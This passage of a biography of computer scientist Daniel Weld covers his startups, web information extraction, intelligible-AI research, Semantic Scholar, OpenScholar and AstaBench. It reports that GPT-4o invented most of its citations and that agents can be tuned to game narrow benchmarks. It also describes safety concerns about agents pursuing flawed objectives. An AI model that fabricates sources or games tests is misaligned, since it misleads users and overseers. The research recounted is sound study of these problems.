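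Sources disagree about who founded the company. AI2 lists Weld as a co-founder, while the investor database Zonebourse names only Greg Lauckhart, Jay Bartot and William Hodgman, who was the company's chief executive.

Media Metrix, which measured website audiences, agreed to buy AdRelevance for up to $65.7 million in shares. According to InternetNews' *Media Metrix to Acquire AdRelevance*, about $6.3 million of that depended on AdRelevance meeting goals after the sale. MediaPost's *NetRatings Acquires AdRelevance From JMM* (2002) reported that NetRatings bought nearly all of AdRelevance's assets in April 2002, after the dot-com crash, for only $8.5 million.

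Nimble Technology made software for combining data after extraction. The software accepted a single query, collected the relevant data from an organisation's separate databases, which might never have been designed to work together, and combined the results using XML, a text format for labelled data. Weld started the company in June 1999 with Alon Halevy, a database researcher in his department, and Linden Rhoads, a former internet executive. It grew out of a five-year university research project. Weld and Halevy published several papers in this period on answering queries over data from many sources, including a 1999 paper on a system that adapts as a query runs.

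Nimble raised $30 million but struggled to find customers. The Seattle Times' *California firm buys Seattle's Nimble* (2003) described one of its last efforts, a proposal to let officials who approve visas search FBI, CIA and immigration databases together. Nimble had been invited to join some pilot projects but had won no contracts.

Actuate, a California company that made reporting software, bought Nimble on 25 July 2003 for less than $10 million and planned to keep about 13 of its 30 employees. According to its 2003 annual report, Actuate spent $3.016 million in cash on the purchase, net of the cash Nimble held.

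The Seattle venture-capital firm Madrona invested in all three companies, and Weld became a venture partner there in 2001. On Madrona's *Dan Weld* page, he says he learned from this work that distinctive technology is good, but understanding "unsatisfied customer pain is much better".

### From single sites to the whole web

Wrappers suit pages that a program has generated from a database, where every record has the same form. But most information on the web is in ordinary sentences, and a separate wrapper for every site would be impractical. In the 2000s Weld worked with Etzioni and others on web-scale information extraction, which turns text or web pages into structured facts.

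Their KnowItAll project, presented in 2004, looked for facts without hand-labelled examples. One way to do this is to use phrases like "cities such as Lyon", where the wording suggests that Lyon is a city. A single page may be wrong, so the researchers also checked candidate facts using statistics from across the web. A name that often appears after "cities such as" is more likely to be a city than one that appears there once.

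KnowItAll still needed a list of the kinds of facts to look for. Open information extraction removed this requirement by taking the relation, such as "is the capital of", from the sentence itself. From "Actuate bought Nimble", a program would extract the two companies and the relation "bought", even if nobody had asked about acquisitions. Etzioni, Banko, Soderland and Weld described the approach in *Communications of the ACM* in 2008. The drawback is that the same relation can appear under many names, such as "bought", "acquired" and "took over", which a program has to recognise as equivalent before it can combine the facts.

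Weld also looked for ready-made training data. Many Wikipedia articles have an infobox, a panel that summarises facts such as a town's population, and the same facts often appear in the article's text. In *Automatically Semantifying Wikipedia* (2007), Fei Wu and Weld used these matches as training examples, so that a program could learn how sentences express a fact and then fill in infoboxes that lacked it. The paper won the best paper award at CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management.

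The same idea works with any database of known facts. If a database records that a person was born in Paris, a program can collect sentences that mention both the person and Paris and treat them as examples of how people write about births. This is weak supervision, because nobody checks the examples and some will be wrong, such as a sentence that says the person died in Paris. If the person was both born in Paris and died there, some sentences will express one fact, some the other and some neither.

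In *Knowledge-Based Weak Supervision for Information Extraction of Overlapping Relations* (2011), Raphael Hoffmann, Weld and three colleagues presented a method that allowed two things to be related in more than one way, where a simpler approach would assume a single relation. The year before, Hoffmann, Congle Zhang and Weld had published *Learning 5000 Relational Extractors*. Such methods were meant to avoid the hand-labelling that extracting thousands of relations would otherwise require.

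Today a general-purpose language model can often extract facts from a page by following a written instruction, without being trained separately for each site or relation.

### Interfaces and fellowships

Weld also worked with Krzysztof Gajos, and later Jacob Wobbrock, on SUPPLE, a system that generates user interfaces automatically. It chooses controls and layout by solving an optimisation problem, so it can adapt an application's interface to people with different motor or visual abilities. Their 2008 paper on interfaces for people with motor impairments won a best paper award at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

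Weld became a fellow of AAAI, the American AI society, in 1999 and of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in 2020. Madrona dates his fellowship of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) to 2006, but the *ACM Fellows* list from SIGAI, the ACM's own AI group, gives 2005.

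## Human-AI interaction, Semantic Scholar and public views, 2013 to 2026

From about 2010 Weld also studied crowdsourcing, in which many people complete small paid tasks online. Workers make mistakes, so a program that manages them must decide when a second answer is worth paying for. Weld worked with Mausam, Christopher Lin, Jonathan Bragg and others to apply planning methods to such decisions. One is whether to spend a budget on a large set of training examples with some wrong labels or a smaller, more reliable set. One of the group's papers, on sorting items into categories, won the best paper award at a 2013 conference on human computation, according to AI2.

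Weld also returned to AI safety. In January 2015 he signed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, according to the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015). The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks to human survival. The institute later backed one of Weld's projects with a recommended grant of $200,000. According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Daniel Weld* (2016), the project addressed harmful side effects, the problem of the 1994 First Law paper, in agents that learn by trial and error or face uncertain outcomes.

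In an interview for the same article, Weld put more weight on understanding what a machine has learned, which he called "the key problem to solve" in AI safety. He was especially concerned about "unknown unknowns", cases where a program is wrong but highly confident. For example, a program trained only on pictures of brown and black dogs might classify a white dog as not a dog with high confidence. Having the program ask a person for help when its confidence is low would not catch this error.

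He also wanted agents to get a person's approval before carrying out unfamiliar plans. An agent could go ahead with actions it had often seen people take, but it should check first if it found a clever way to reach its goal through a rarely used action. Over time it would learn which actions needed confirmation. Unlike the 1994 scheme, this doesn't require anyone to list the harms in advance.

### A test for intelligible AI

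Weld and his doctoral student Gagan Bansal set out the full argument in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), which the grant helped fund. The paper appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in June 2019.

An existing test of whether people understand a model was whether they can predict its output. Weld and Bansal proposed a test based on "what if" questions, under which a model is intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change to one input would change the output, and can reliably adjust that response. This test is easier to pass, because anyone who can predict every output can also predict the effect of a change, but the reverse is not true. Passing it requires much the same comparative analysis that Weld's thesis required of a program.

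A simple model for judging whether a review is positive passes the test even if it uses thousands of words, because each word has a weight that shows how the judgment would change if the word were missing.

Weld and Bansal argued that highly accurate systems still need to be intelligible, because a system may be optimizing the wrong objective. It is hard to specify everything that matters. A hiring program, for instance, should balance productivity, ethics and the law. A program that scores perfectly on a flawed measure still does the wrong thing, but people who understand it have a chance to notice. Weld and Bansal also noted that conditions can change after training, that users can give better instructions if they know why a system acted as it did, and that courts may need to assign blame for an accident. They cited the European Union's data protection law as giving citizens a right to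 an explanation.

The same argument applies to planners like those Weld built in the 1990s, because their proofs rely on descriptions of actions that are usually only approximate.

### Two routes to intelligibility

One route is to use a model simple enough to understand directly. Weld and Bansal's main example was the GA²M, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from single features and from pairs of features:

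$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $y$ is the prediction, $\beta_0$ is a constant and each $x_j$ is a feature, such as a patient's age. Each function $f_j$ can be any curve, so the model can capture complicated effects, and a person can still examine each curve separately.

Rich Caruana and colleagues had trained such a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One of its 56 components showed that a history of asthma lowered the risk, which made no medical sense. The likely reason was that asthma patients with lung trouble receive prompt, aggressive treatment. The model was accurate on its test data, but it would have badly underestimated the danger to an asthma patient who had not had that treatment. Because doctors could see the error, they could set the asthma term to zero, or add a feature recording whether the patient had recently seen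 a lung specialist and retrain the model.

A more complex model trained on the same data could make the same mistake without anyone noticing. But GA²Ms work well only with a moderate number of meaningful features. The number of feature pairs to inspect grows with the square of the number of features. Neural networks are also much more accurate for images, sound and text, which can have millions of features.

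The other approach is to keep the complex model and explain it with a simpler one. LIME, a method by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues, does this for one decision at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, records what the complex model predicts for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. For a photograph, LIME can alter whole regions and show which ones affected the answer. The simple model is meant to be accurate only near that input.

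A complete account of a large network's calculation would be impossible to follow, and any simplification leaves something out, possibly the part that mattered. Weld and Bansal proposed letting people question the explanation. In their imagined example, a program correctly labels a photograph as a fish, but the explanation highlights the sea anemones behind the fish. The user asks which training images most influenced the decision, then erases the background and runs the program again to see whether the answer changes.

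They also cited the psychologist Derek Koehler's finding that merely explaining a claim makes people think it is more likely to be true. If so, an explanation could make people trust a wrong answer.

### Testing explanations on people

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people make better decisions with an AI. The paper appeared at the CHI conference in 2021, with Weld as the last of its eight authors.

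Earlier studies had found that people did better when an AI explained its advice, but in those studies the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%, so the best policy would have been to leave the people out. Bansal and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations could produce complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

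The researchers therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In two tasks, participants judged whether a beer or book review was mainly positive or negative. In the third, they answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and 65% of the 20 LSAT questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, had about 100 in each group.

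Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer. For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote short arguments, because no program at the time could produce reasonable ones. Some explanations also included support for the second most likely answer, either always or only when the AI's confidence was low. On the review tasks, participants earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, a score they could not reach by copying the AI.

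Every group that worked with the AI was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people alone averaged 82% accuracy, while those who saw the AI's answer and confidence averaged 89%. The same help raised accuracy by 2.2% on book reviews and 20.1% on the LSAT, relative to people alone.

No type of explanation significantly improved people's accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, people who also saw highlighted words averaged 88%, compared with 89% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explaining the AI's answer made people more likely to be right when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and LSAT questions it also made them more likely to be wrong when the AI was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

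Book reviews were an exception. Explanations improved accuracy on them by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes there and learned to rely on it less.

Participants' opinions didn't reliably reflect how much they benefited. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the best hand-made explanations said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, yet the two groups were about equally accurate. The experiment used short tasks and paid online workers, so it doesn't show how a doctor or judge would respond, but it casts doubt on the assumption that an explanation will help people catch an AI's mistakes.

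In a May 2023 paper, "In Search of Verifiability", Raymond Fok and Weld reviewed earlier experiments and argued that when AI advises people, explanations rarely help the two together do better than either alone. In their view, an explanation helps only if it lets a person check whether the answer is correct, and for many tasks no explanation can do that. A person can easily check a route through a maze, for example, but not a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend.

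Checking an AI's answer is more practical when the question is about published research, because the AI can point to the passage it relied on. By then, Weld was running a service built on such research.

### Semantic Scholar

Weld moved to Ai2 in stages. In March 2018 he listed the University of Washington and Microsoft Research as his affiliations. According to an unofficial online profile, he joined Ai2 in 2018 as a senior research manager, then in 2021 retired from the university with emeritus status and was appointed to lead Semantic Scholar.

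He did not start the service. Ai2 launched Semantic Scholar in November 2015, when Etzioni was chief executive.

Semantic Scholar collects records and PDF files from publishers, preprint archives and other sources. Its software extracts each paper's title, authors, text and list of references, merges duplicate records, and matches each reference to the paper it cites. These matches form a graph in which papers are points and citations are the links between them. Readers can follow the links from a paper back to the work it cites or forward to later papers that cite it. Much of this applies the information extraction of Weld's earlier career to research papers. For example, a 2022 paper he co-wrote describes a method that uses the visual grouping of text on a page to identify the parts of a PDF.

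In 2020 Arman Cohan, Weld and others trained a language model to represent each paper as a list of numbers, using citations as a sign that two papers are related. Related papers get similar lists, so a program can recommend one to readers of another even if neither cites the other.

Weld (2024), in *AI for Scientific Assessment*, reported that Semantic Scholar had 8 million monthly users, 221 million papers and more than 30 data sources as of September 2024. Other programs can also query its data, and by August 2025 they were doing so more than 1.5 billion times a year.

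Weld's team also built tools to help people read papers. One shows the definition of a term or symbol where it appears, so readers don't have to search for it. Another, Scim, highlights important sentences for skimming and lets readers choose how many to show. A third generates one-sentence summaries, called TLDRs. When the team replaced the opening of each abstract in its email alerts with these summaries, clicks fell by 6% and unsubscribing did not increase. Readers may have lost interest, or the summaries may have helped them skip irrelevant papers. To find out which, the team compared clicks that led someone to save a paper with clicks that did not.

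In the same 2024 talk, Weld advised scientists to choose AI tools that show their sources and let users verify the answers.

### OpenScholar

Researchers from Ai2, the University of Washington and other institutions built OpenScholar, a system that answers research questions. Akari Asai led the work, and Weld was one of more than 20 authors on the paper, which appeared in *Nature* in February 2026.

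The system works in four steps:

1. **Retrieval.** It searches 45 million open-access papers for passages relevant to the question and ranks them.
2. **Drafting.** A language model writes an answer from the best passages and cites them.
3. **Self-checking.** The model criticises its own draft, for example for leaving out a topic. It searches again if necessary and revises the text.
4. **Citation.** It checks that the statements that need support have a passage behind them, and adds missing citations.

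The paper found that general-purpose models often invented references when they had no search tool. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, invented 78% to 90% of its citations, while OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts. Experts preferred answers from OpenScholar's small model to answers written by other experts in 51% of comparisons, and in 70% when OpenScholar used GPT-4o to write the answers. They preferred answers from GPT-4o alone in 32% of comparisons.

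The advantage over GPT-4o therefore came largely from searching and checking, which many commercial assistants now also do. A citation shows only where a claim came from, so the reader still has to judge whether the cited study is any good.

Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) traces both the report-writing feature of Ai2's newer assistant, Asta, and DR Tulu, an agent that searches in several steps to write longer reports, to this research. On 1 December 2026, Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* announced a successor to DR Tulu, a small, fully open model with 4 billion parameters that Ai2 trained entirely in simulated search environments.

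### Asta and AstaBench

Ai2 launched Asta on 26 August 2025. According to Ai2's *Asta* (2025), it could find papers and explain why each was relevant, and it could summarise the research on a question with a citation for every claim. Selected partners could also use it to analyse data they supplied. The summaries drew on Semantic Scholar's collection.

It came with AstaBench, a set of more than 2,400 problems for testing research agents. Its 11 benchmarks cover understanding the literature, writing and running code, analysing data, and carrying out a project from start to finish. Agents can search only papers published before a set date, which keeps the comparison fair over time. AstaBench also reports what each agent costs to run, because an agent can often improve its accuracy by attempting a task many times and choosing the answer by vote.

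Ai2 tested 57 agents based on 22 designs, and only 18 could handle every benchmark. Asta v0, an experimental agent that combines several language models and differs from the public version of Asta, scored highest at 53.0% (52.5% in the press release). A standard agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 10 points lower but took less engineering and cost less to run. The same design scored 31% with the cheaper GPT-5 mini and 20% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Agents did best on literature tasks and worst on data analysis.

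Ai2 designed both the test and the winning agent, Asta v0, so the test may have favoured that agent, although outsiders can inspect the code for both. The scores date from August 2025 and are a poor guide to what research agents can do now, because much stronger models have come out since.

At a 2015 workshop, during discussion of the Winograd Schema Challenge, Weld argued that researchers would find ways to game any narrow AI test without making real progress. In the challenge, a program must identify what a pronoun refers to in sentences that seem to require common sense. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) concluded that Weld and other early critics had been right, because programs had solved the test without acquiring general common sense. AstaBench is much broader, but developers can still tune their agents to it.

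Asta was a team project, and Ai2 did not attribute any particular component to Weld. In the launch announcement, he said the team had focused on problems its members faced as researchers.

### Weld's current post

That announcement, from August 2025, is the latest dated evidence of Weld's position. It lists him as "Chief Scientist at Ai2", while the March 2025 notice from the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences listed only his Semantic Scholar role at Ai2. The new wording could reflect a wider role or simply shorten the old title. An undated page from the university's Lab for Human-AI Interaction gives the Semantic Scholar title.

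GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that Ali Farhadi stepped down as Ai2's chief executive in March 2026. It is unclear whether Weld's post changed afterwards.

### Public views on AI risk and jobs

In April 2015, Weld and his colleague Pedro Domingos told the student newspaper that fears of a machine takeover were greatly exaggerated but that concern about robots replacing workers was valid, according to the department's news site, UW CSE (2015).

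He developed the point in a May 2016 GeekWire column, "The real threat of artificial intelligence", writing that computers have "no hidden goals or secret motivations". According to a summary by UW CSE (2016), he worried most about people's failure to act. Weld warned that AI could drive people out of production altogether, which might lead to serious unrest, "perhaps even revolt or revolution". He concluded that the real problem was how to share the wealth fairly.

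The column dismissed malevolent AI, but Weld still saw a danger in AI that does what it is told. His slides for a university lecture that autumn, *Beneficial AI*, list unemployment and the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" scenario as important concerns. The scenario is named after the story of an apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. Under it, Weld listed the problem of specifying constraints and goals, which he had worked on since 1994, and explainable AI, on which he would soon publish.

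In January 2017 Weld attended a Future of Life Institute conference on beneficial AI and signed the Asilomar Principles, guidelines for AI research that came out of it. In the institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, he named the chance to talk with economists and lawyers as a highlight. While still a full professor, he gave a talk at Harvard about utopian and darker outcomes of AI. According to Harvard's notice of the talk, he thought the good outcome was more likely, but only if people first dealt with several social and technical problems.

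Weld has published less about regulation. His 2018 article with Bansal discussed data protection law and liability as reasons to make AI intelligible, and did not propose new rules.

His later talks have been mostly about making AI useful to scientists. In the abstract for a talk at MIT (MIT CSAIL, *Daniel Weld*), he wrote that interfaces must help people manage AI's unpredictable and inexplicable behaviour and its serious errors, such as language models' false statements.

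In October 2026 he and Etzioni published a light-hearted glossary on GeekWire, in *Etzioni on AI* (Etzioni and Weld, 2026). They defined more than 35 phrases of the AI era, including "deepfakes", "bragawatts" and "P(doom)", shorthand for someone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. They also coined a few of their own, such as "promptatory" and "agentsomnia".
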